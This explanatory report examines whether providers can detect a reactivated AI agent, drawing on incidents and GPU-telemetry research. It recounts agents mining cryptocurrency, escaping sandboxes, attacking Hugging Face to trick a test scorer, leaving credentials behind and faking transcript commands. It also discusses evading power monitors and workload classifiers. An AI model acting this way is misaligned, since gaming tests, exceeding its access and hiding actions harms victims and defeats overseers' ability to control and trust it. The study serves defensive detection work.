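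The developers first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent issuing the commands that caused it. No task called for mining or probing the network. In one instance, the agent also opened an outgoing connection that could let an outside computer reach into the server, bypassing defences that block only incoming traffic.

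The firewall alerts showed which server was involved and when. To trace the activity to the agent, the developers also needed to know what the agent was doing at that moment. They could find out because they had built the training system, which passed every request from the agent's sandbox to the model through an intermediary program. Each request included the full history of the task. If an outside customer had rented the same servers, Alibaba Cloud would have had the alerts but probably not logs of these requests. It might well have suspected a hacked machine, as the developers did at first.

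The paper does not explain why no GPU reading alerted the developers, but it was probably because the agent mined on GPUs they had already set aside for training. Training and mining both keep a GPU busy and drawing power, so the readings may have changed little. The agent also didn't need to start a new server, which would have left an entry in the control-plane log. The developers write that the mining raised their operating costs, but costs also rise when a training run takes longer than planned, which can happen for many reasons. The graphs they used to follow the model's progress did not give the first warning either.

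Network rules suited this case better. A training server usually needs to reach only a few known destinations, so a single connection to a mining service can break a rule, regardless of how little data it carries or what the server did the day before. The paper is good evidence that network rules can expose an agent, but not of how quickly or reliably they do so, because it doesn't report dates, the number of alerts, or the delay between the first mining and the first alert.

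A reactivated agent might break the same rules if it mined cryptocurrency to pay for its computing, but it might not if it only loaded its weights and answered requests, because its traffic would look like that of many AI services. A provider also can't impose a short list of permitted destinations on customers who rent GPUs for their own purposes.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there and get onto the internet through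 flaws in the store.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR, which OpenAI also allowed to investigate, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

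Published accounts date the start of the attack differently because they count from different events. OpenAI dates it from 8 July, when agents got out of the test environment. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. But the agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recovered action came 2 days and 9½ hours later. Hugging Face says the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits a breach that began on 11 July.

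The table combines the companies' records. All clock times are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the improvised board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store; around this time an internal OpenAI team notices board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports network scanning; responders trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
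| 5 July | After the store fails, responders find that agents have administrator-level control, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server returns internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
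| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was involved |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports unusual use of internal identities |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection publicly |

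### How each company found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion no later than 13 July, within about two and a half days of the first leak from its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security measurements, and several signals together revealed the break-in. Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response could have been faster.

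When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had already concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. The attack had involved many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. But the company could not tell whether the agents used someone's hosted model or an open-weight model on private machines. It later built its detailed timeline from the agent's own logs, which it had recovered from a code sandbox and which few victims would have. The choice of targets was another clue. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym.

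OpenAI, by contrast, knew about its agents' misconduct but not about the break-in. On 27 June its responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and knew that agents were using the package store as a message board, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they found a much more serious compromise, and two days later OpenAI resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert had already led responders to the right agents, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

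OpenAI's list of key events shows no alert between 5 and 19 July, although agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The alert that led to the discovery came about eleven and a half days later and was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

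OpenAI and Hugging Face needed each other's evidence to connect their investigations. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. The companies made the connection within a day of OpenAI's alert, but a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents.

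### What the agents left behind

OpenAI's agents left behind tokens and accounts that could still work after a long pause. On 9 July they obtained one-year access tokens for the package store, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store. They used these to create a new administrator credential and regain control, six days after the most recent key theft in OpenAI's account. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could issue themselves new credentials whenever they wanted. This episode is the closest either incident comes to a reactivation, though the agents that regained control were not the ones that had left the material.

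A search for model files would have missed this too, because the earlier agents had left only what other agents needed to continue their work. Unusual use of identities associated with the store triggered the alert that day, so the useful records were much like a cloud company's control-plane log.

OpenAI had first tried to shut the agents out after the compromise of early July, by rebuilding the package store, removing the shared credential from new jobs and blocking the paths that the agents had used. The new store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later, by another route. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route existed, and thinks that this training probably reinforced the habit of using such channels. Removing one agent's access would not prevent a new copy of the same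 model from trying again.

The shutdown after the breach is better evidence about quiet copies. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint misbehaved. The company owned the machines and knew which models it was looking for, yet it took six more days to find and shut down this lightly used checkpoint.

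Another incident took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company learned of it only in August, at least six weeks later.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log them systematically. As with the account thefts, these are only the cases that somebody discovered, and the forgotten checkpoint suggests that a company could overlook at least a few lightly used agents for a while.

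### What a provider would have seen

OpenAI could read its agents' instructions, the commands they ran, and their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It gave METR about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. From these, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A company that rented GPUs to OpenAI would normally have seen only signs of heavy use by a customer whose business is running AI agents.

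The records were available but hard to use. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly or entirely to have AI models analyse data and run experiments. That would be about $300 per transcript if all of it had gone on the transcripts. METR warns that the models it relied on were often unreliable and that its data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

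The agents had also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Every case it noticed was a small test, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcript. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record. A provider has an advantage here because it collects its billing and network records outside the customer's machine.

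OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought to far more of its tests and training. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, and METR did not examine the company's safeguards. The method depends on reading what the model writes, so the only outside providers that could use something similar are those that host the model.

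Companies that host models may still misjudge the requests they read. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An agent could also run an open-weight model on machines it controls, and its requests would then never reach a company that checks them.

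Two incidents more closely resemble what an outside provider would face. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for reaching other systems. The program did not require a login, and the agents gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which it ran. Modal has confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not compromised. OpenAI's report does not mention any alert from Modal. From Modal's side, a customer's container was running code and exchanging internet traffic, as many containers do.

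On 26 May, other agents had used leaked access tokens to set up two small relay programs on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July attack, and it mentions no alert from Hugging Face about either program in its report. Because the tokens were valid and creating applications is a normal use of Spaces, a provider could have recorded every step and still had no particular reason to investigate.

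In July, by contrast, the agents took credentials from Hugging Face's servers and spread from one group of machines to another. Elastic, which sells detection software, says it already has rules for detecting those types of behavior. They are signs of an attack, whether or not an AI agent carries it out. A reactivated agent that behaved this way would give a provider a reason to shut it down, but one that resumed work in a customer's account with a valid token would look more like the relay programs in May.

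## An open-weight model run inside breached clouds, and what serving a model looks like

OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting down the models they used, because those models ran on machines it controlled. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on the developer's machines. In September 2026, Google reported that intruders had installed open-weight models inside clouds they had breached. People apparently operated these models, and nothing suggests the models had been dormant. But the setup closely matches the first form of reactivation, in which stored weights start running on someone else's GPUs.

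### What Google reported about UNC6508

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the finding on 8 September in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) calls the deployment "suspected activity" by UNC6508, Google's name for an espionage group that it links to China. According to Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026), the suspicion concerns who was responsible, so Google observed the models and suspects that UNC6508 installed them. Some retellings omit this distinction. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, for example, says that Google observed a China-linked group installing them.

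World Journal's *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測*, which draws on a report by NBC News, adds that the breached clouds had no connection to the organisations the hackers were spying on. If so, the intruders wanted these clouds for their computing power and could have used those of any organisation with suitable GPUs. The newspaper also quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejecting the allegations.

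Google is more certain about the group's other activities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google has observed UNC6508 targeting proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Ticong describes an earlier investigation that traced the group's attacks to 2023. In one case, the intruders installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year. An intruder with that much time could leave a model's weights and a timer on a server and come back months later.

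The press accounts omit the names of the model and the victims, which GPUs the model used, how long it ran, and how Google found it. Google's investigators may have come across it while following the group through breached networks for other reasons, without using any bill or GPU reading. That is a guess, but because it is possible, the case can't count as evidence that a provider's measurements expose a hidden model.

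### Who can still notice a local model

An agent that runs its own model sends its prompts to a serving program on the same machine or private network, so no model company can log them, refuse them or close the account. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told NBC that this lets hackers avoid the monitoring and safeguards of commercial chatbots, according to World Journal.

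World Journal describes the method as a way to query a model without leaving records, which is true of the model company's records. The GPU still draws power and uses memory, and its owner can measure both. Ticong writes that, with this method, detection depends more heavily on the victim's own cloud security controls. The provider can measure the machine from outside, but it needs the victim to ask its staff whether anyone started the workload.

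Ticong advises organisations to match any sudden GPU use, new server or unexpected cost to an approved project and a named user. Research institutions, which UNC6508 targets, may find this hard because they already use a lot of computing power and many of their projects start and stop without much notice.

Ticong also warns that resetting a stolen password doesn't remove the servers and scheduled jobs that an intruder created before the reset. A job set to start a dormant agent in six months would still be there, and it could run without anyone logging in again.

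### How many GPUs the model needs

A restart is easier to notice if the agent has to rent a large group of GPUs, so the size of its model matters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes = 140 GB

Quantisation, which means rounding each parameter so that it takes fewer bits, makes the model smaller at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits:

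70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes = 35 GB

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store the scaling factors that the rounding requires.

The model needs further memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for the next token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and its size for a standard model is:

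context memory = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens × conversations

The 2 stands for keys and values. KV heads are the separate groups of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each group holds per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

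Besides the weights, an agent therefore needs about 10 GB for 30,000 tokens of context and about 33 GB for 100,000.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured AI workloads on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The table uses the memory sizes listed in the paper to show how many GPUs of each type the 70-billion-parameter model would need, and how much memory would be left for context. The serving program would also use some of the remaining memory.

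| GPU | Memory per GPU | GPUs needed at 16 bits | Memory left | GPUs needed at 4 bits | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 48 GB | 4 | 52 GB | 1 | 13 GB |
| A100 or H100 | 80 GB | 2 | 20 GB | 1 | 45 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 2 | 142 GB | 1 | 106 GB |

One H200 could hold the 16-bit weights, but the remaining 1 GB would leave almost no room for context. Three L40S cards would have the same problem, and serving programs usually split a model across two, four or eight GPUs rather than three.

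At 4 bits, the model fits on any one of these GPUs. Even the L40S would have room for roughly 40,000 tokens of context, or somewhat fewer after accounting for the memory the serving program uses. An agent with a fairly large model can therefore restart on a single rented GPU, which is about the smallest order a GPU customer can place.

### From GPU allocation to a loaded model

If the agent doesn't already have a GPU, its first trace is the request for a new server. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 another attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start high-performance GPU servers at a victim's expense. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes what appears to be the same intruder then trying to get more GPU capacity. An agent that takes over a GPU its victim is already renting doesn't need to start a server or seek more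 capacity.

Next, the weights have to reach the machine. Downloading 140 GB over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 112 seconds, and 35 GB takes at least 28. A provider that measures network volume would see a sharp peak, but many legitimate customers download the same public models from the same repositories. A dormant agent with a stored copy skips the download, but the provider may still see a large read from storage, because servers often reach cloud disks over the provider's internal network. Restoring a database backup can cause a similar read.

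The serving program then copies the weights into GPU memory. Memory use rises quickly, then stays roughly level while the model is loaded, whether or not anyone sends it a prompt. This is one of the clearest signs that a model is being kept ready for use, but it is weak evidence of which model it is. Serving programs such as vLLM, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their inference tests, normally reserve most of the free GPU memory in advance for context, so memory use can look almost the same for a small model and a large one.

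Memory use, power, temperature and utilisation are among the NVML counters, the basic readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves. Utilisation is the share of recent time in which the GPU was doing any work, so it can be close to 100% even when most of the chip's circuits are waiting for data. Power is a better indication of how hard the GPU is working.

Wang and colleagues recorded power about ten times a second. While a serving program started, power held steady at one level and then at another, with brief bursts as it prepared its code for the GPU. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, began with two similar levels, so the start-up pattern alone doesn't distinguish inference from training.

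Once the server was ready but had not received a request, the median power was 72.9 W on an A100, 126.3 W on an H100 and 120.9 W on an H200. These are under a fifth of the GPUs' power limits (400 W for the A100 and 700 W for the other two). Another H100 host in the same study drew only 77.8 W in this state. A provider that treated 100 W as the sign of a loaded model on an H100 would have missed the model on that host, so it would need a separate baseline for each machine.

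### Reading, writing and waiting

A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. It can process many tokens at once, so the speed of this stage is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which GPUs drew 80–90% of their rated power during prefill. On an H100, that would be 560 to 630 W.

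Prefill is often very short. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes a 70-billion-parameter model about 280 trillion operations. Two H100s can together perform up to about 1,980 trillion a second at 16 bits, so they need at least 0.14 seconds, and usually more because GPUs rarely reach their maximum speed. A provider that records power once a minute would not see a peak this short. Even Wang and colleagues' inference tests used a smoothed sensor value, which weakens peaks lasting less than a second.

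In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the weights from its memory again, and its arithmetic circuits spend much of that time waiting. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can read its own memory, therefore limits the speed. Two H100s can read about 6,700 GB a second between them, which sets a ceiling for the 16-bit model when it answers a single request:

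6,700 ÷ 140 ≈ 48 tokens per second

One H100 running the 4-bit version can generate at most about 96 tokens per second. At these speeds, generating a 500-token answer (decode) takes at least 5 to 10 seconds, many times longer than reading the short prompt, so decode is usually the easier stage to measure. Wilkins and colleagues report that a GPU draws 40–60% of its rated maximum power during decode, or 280 to 420 W on an H100.

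An agent also has to wait for its tools. After it writes a command, the model is idle while the command runs on an ordinary processor or another server. Power should then fall to the level of a loaded but unused model, while memory use stays the same. Neither study measured an agent using tools, but both recorded GPUs with gaps between requests. Wilkins and colleagues sent an H100 an average of one request every four seconds. Its power rose when a request arrived, held steady while the model wrote, and dropped when the answer ended. Wang and colleagues found that sparse or irregular requests let GPUs fall back to idle, which widened the range of a server's power readings from about 20 W to 1,100 W. Power did not return to idle when requests arrived continuously.

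A provider that recorded power use several times a second could therefore probably work out, without reading the prompts, when a lone agent was thinking and when it was waiting for a tool. But the provider couldn't tell from this pattern what the work was for, and other software can produce the same pattern.

Both studies measured power on test machines. Wilkins and colleagues also simulated a data centre's power demand, using records of real traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The same stages could be harder to separate on a provider's machines, because they may run other serving programs and several customers may share a server.

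### One request compared with 256

Wang and colleagues used their measurements to fit a formula that estimates a GPU server's average power from the type of GPU, the size of the model, the number of requests in progress and a few other settings. Its median error was 2.7% on the 253 runs used to fit it. They designed it for planning electricity supply, but it can also be used to estimate how much the power use of one agent differs from that of a service with many users.

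For one GPU at its normal clock speed with an unquantised model, the formula is:

power = idle power + power scale × σ(z)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which lies between 0 and 1. The load z rises with the size of the model and the length of the requests, and generally with the number of requests in progress. Because σ levels off as z grows, each additional request eventually adds very little power.

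For an H100 with a model of 8 billion parameters and requests of typical length in the tests, z is about 0.37 when one request is always in progress and about 3.47 when there are 256. The idle power is 126.3 W and the power scale is 537 W:

- One request: 126.3 + 537 × 0.591 ≈ 444 W
- 256 requests: 126.3 + 537 × 0.970 ≈ 647 W

So 256 times as many simultaneous requests raise the power by less than half. A GPU that answers one request after another without a break already draws well over three times as much power as one with a model loaded but unused. Even a single busy agent is therefore easy to distinguish from an idle machine, if someone records the power.

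The estimate for one request is slightly above the range Wilkins and colleagues give for decode. The formula estimates an average over whole requests, including prefill, and the published range comes from other models and settings.

The rise is so small because the GPU can read the weights once to generate a token for each of many conversations. In Wang and colleagues' tests, going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests cut the energy for each output token by a factor of 17 to 72. Companies that serve many users therefore try to run many requests on each GPU at once, whereas a lone agent wastes most of its GPU's capacity. The provider can't easily measure this waste, because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer's machine has produced.

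Tool use lowers an agent's average. Suppose it calls its model every 30 seconds, as in the earlier comparison with stolen accounts, and the model works for 15 of them. The GPU alternates between about 444 W and 126 W, and its average is:

(444 + 126.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 285 W

A provider that stored only one-minute averages would see a steady 285 W and miss the pauses that might have suggested an agent.

An agent could also disguise its power draw by slowing the GPU's clock. Wang and colleagues locked the clock of a rented H100 at various speeds with a standard NVIDIA command. According to their formula, lowering it from 1,980 to 600 MHz cuts the power above idle by about three quarters. An agent with administrator rights on its machine might be able to do the same. But the GPU also reports its clock speed, and a provider that collected this reading might find it suspicious that a customer was running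 a rented H100 at a third of its speed.

### What ordinary customers have in common with an agent

Serving many users also takes more memory than running one agent. On Llama 3.1 70B, 64 conversations of 8,000 tokens each would take up about 168 GB of context memory, more than the model's 16-bit weights. One agent with a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about a fifth as much context memory.

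The table compares an agent that runs its own model with a busy public service and lists ordinary customers whose machines could look like the agent's. Neither study measured traffic or working hours, so those entries are reasonable expectations.

| Trace | One agent with its own model | Busy public service | Ordinary customers that resemble the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | One or two | Several or many | A small company with a private chatbot |
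| GPU memory | Rises once, then stays level | The same, on more GPUs | Anyone who keeps a model loaded |
| Power | Moves between idle and moderate or high | High for long periods | A programmer's coding agent, or a chatbot with few visitors |
| Incoming traffic | Little, because the agent and the model may share a machine | Requests from many addresses | An internal tool, or a program that summarises documents |
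| Working hours | Any | Usually follows its users' day | Jobs that run overnight |

These features mostly separate small users from large ones. A provider could use them to rule out the busiest public services, which look least like a lone agent, but many legitimate customers would remain. The closest match to an unauthorised agent is a company's own coding agent on a rented GPU. It loads the same open-weight model, reads long prompts, writes commands and waits for them to finish. Its power and memory readings could be almost identical to the unauthorised agent's.

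A chatbot with few visitors is a slightly poorer match for an agent. Its requests come in over the network when someone types a question, whereas an agent's next request usually follows as soon as a tool finishes. A provider with fine enough measurements might be able to tell the two apart by comparing power use with incoming traffic. But an agent that takes instructions from outside would also receive traffic before it started work, and a legitimate program working through a folder of documents would not.

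The provider can narrow the search further by looking at the account's history. If a university's GPU server has been idle for six months and then reads 35 GB from its disk, fills its memory and starts alternating between 126 W and 444 W, the provider has good reason to think that someone has started serving a model. But the readings would be the same whether a researcher had returned to an old project or an intruder was using the researcher's account.

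## Experiments that classify GPU workloads from telemetry

A provider with thousands of GPUs can't have people check every machine's power graph, so it would need a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new readings into categories. Several research groups have built classifiers for GPU telemetry, mostly to help governments enforce limits on training very large AI models. None of them looked for a dormant agent that had restarted, but their experiments are evidence of how much a provider could learn from its own measurements.

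### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a GPU's NVML counters can reveal that someone is training a model on it. They read nine counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory activity, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the GPU. Reading these counters does not measurably slow the customer's work, and it gives the provider no access to prompts or weights.

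The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from the laptop RTX 4050 to the data-centre B200. In 867 of the runs the GPU was training a model, and in 352 it was running inference, mostly with language models. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and 34 recordings of an idle GPU.

The classifier works on windows of readings, usually 30 seconds long. For each window, it calculates 166 features, which are numbers that summarise the counter readings. Most are basic statistics, such as the mean, maximum and variation of each counter. Others measure how often the GPU switches between busy and idle, or how closely a reading resembles one from a few seconds earlier, which reveals a regular rhythm.

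Such features keep information that an average loses. The agent in the earlier example averaged 285 W by spending half its time at 444 W and half at 126 W. The standard deviation, a measure of how far readings typically lie from their mean, would be about 159 W. Relative to the mean, the variation is:

159 ÷ 285 ≈ 0.56

A GPU that drew a steady 285 W would have the same mean but a variation of zero.

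The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the average power was above a certain value. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes, and their combined answer is more reliable than that of any single tree.

A simpler test would measure how many calculations a GPU performs for each byte it reads from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on an H100 with 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Language models processing their prompts matched that range especially closely. The classifier therefore needs data on how the readings change over time.

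### What the accuracy figures measure

A fair test of a classifier uses examples that were not in its training data, so Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test set. A new window began every 15 seconds, and neighbouring windows shared half their readings. If neighbouring windows had been split between the training and test sets, the classifier would have been tested partly on readings it was trained on. The researchers therefore kept all windows from a run in the same group, which is called grouped cross-validation.

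The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. There were about nine runs per program, and the grouping still let different runs of the same program appear on both sides of the split. In a stricter test on ordinary workloads, Rahman and Tajdari left out every run of one program at a time, and an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on the omitted program.

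After training on data from eight GPU models, the classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate on a ninth it had not seen. When the training data came from a single consumer GPU model, accuracy on a data-centre GPU often fell below 50%. A provider would therefore need training data from a range of GPUs, but perhaps not from every type it owns.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is higher than it may seem for a monitor that never stops. One GPU produces 240 overlapping windows an hour:

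240 × 0.0306 ≈ 7 false alarms per GPU per hour

The errors would probably cluster on certain programs, so some customers would set off many alarms and others none. A provider could wait for several alarms in a row or raise the score at which the classifier reports training. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to choose a high threshold to protect legitimate customers, while a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms.

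More than 97% of the classifier's "training" labels were correct, partly because most runs in the data set were training runs. If only 1% of windows came from training, about 25% of the "training" labels would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

### Disguised workloads

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on training disguised as other work. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it with the new examples. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised.

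The table gives the share of disguised training that two versions of the classifier caught. One learned only from ordinary workloads, and the other also learned from disguised workloads, but not from the kind of disguise it was tested on.

| Round | Trained on ordinary workloads only | Trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
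| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker had studied the previous classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Its average on unseen families was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the fifth round. The researchers regard the fifth round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier and designed the workload to evade it.

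Training across several GPUs was harder to hide, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. An agent that runs on one or two GPUs gives a monitor less of this evidence.

The experiment supports using classifiers against a customer who tries to deceive the provider, as long as the provider keeps collecting examples of new disguises. But an agent that runs inference doesn't need to disguise it as another kind of workload.

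### When the readings could be false

All these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls the programs on a machine but not the provider's operating system or hardware, and so can't alter what the provider reads. But when a provider assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the software that reads the counters usually runs inside that machine, where an agent with administrator rights could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari propose signed telemetry, among other protections, for cases where the operator can't be trusted.

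A measurement from outside the computer avoids this weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. The probe detects the magnetic field that the current produces, and they sampled its signal ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Software on the computer can't replace this signal with an old recording or invented numbers, so someone who wanted to change it would have to change the work that the GPU does.

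The ordinary data set has 930 traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. They come from 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which is an idle GPU. A random forest first classifies each trace as AI or non-AI, then classifies the AI traces as training or inference. Most of its 30 features describe how quickly the current fluctuates. When tested on language models that were not in its training data, it classified about 97% of the traces correctly, compared with 55% for labeling every trace "training".

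Accuracy was still 94.6% at a lower rate of about 38,000 samples a second, so a slower and cheaper recorder might be enough. That is still tens of thousands of times the rate of Rahman and Tajdari's readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the language model. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised that to at least 98%, but the rule may not help against a new disguise. They compare their results with Rahman and Tajdari's and give 98.2% as the earlier study's average against unseen disguises. That figure is its accuracy on the whole data set, and its average against unseen disguises is 92.2%.

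The probe requires physical access, which is a serious obstacle for an outside regulator but a smaller one for a provider that owns the machines. The provider would still have to buy and install a probe for each GPU. Many data-centre GPUs plug directly into a server board and have no separate power cable to clamp, so they would need a different sensor. The method was tested on a single H200, so how well it works on other hardware is not established.

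This probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 times a second, so it alone couldn't distinguish a GPU that draws a constant 73 W from one that draws a constant 285 W. An ordinary power meter could. Rahman and Tajdari attached one to a desktop computer and found that the GPU's own power readings closely tracked the extra power drawn at the wall during ordinary work. The meter also picked up activity on the main processor, which GPU counters miss. An agent's tools usually run on that processor. A provider that compared the two measurements might therefore see the processor become busy each time the GPU paused, although a company's own coding agent would produce the same pattern.

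*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes another way to avoid relying on the counters. The monitor gives the GPU small test calculations and measures how they perform. One test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory, which the GPU can read much faster than memory elsewhere in the computer. A provider might use such a test to check whether a supposedly empty GPU had a model loaded, but it would indicate only that something occupied the memory. The tests would also take some of the customer's computing time.

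### Inference is the harder target

Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. A reactivated agent mostly performs inference, so a correct classification would not alert the provider, and a more accurate classifier would be even less likely to flag the agent. The two-step version would label the agent's work "AI, inference", the same label it would give any customer's chatbot.

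Training also has a physical signature that inference lacks. After the model processes a piece of text, training requires a second calculation to work out how the weights should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first. A developer can spread this extra work out but can't train without it. An agent's inference doesn't differ from a customer's in any comparable way. If both run the same model in the same way on similar tasks, a classifier that used only GPU readings would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

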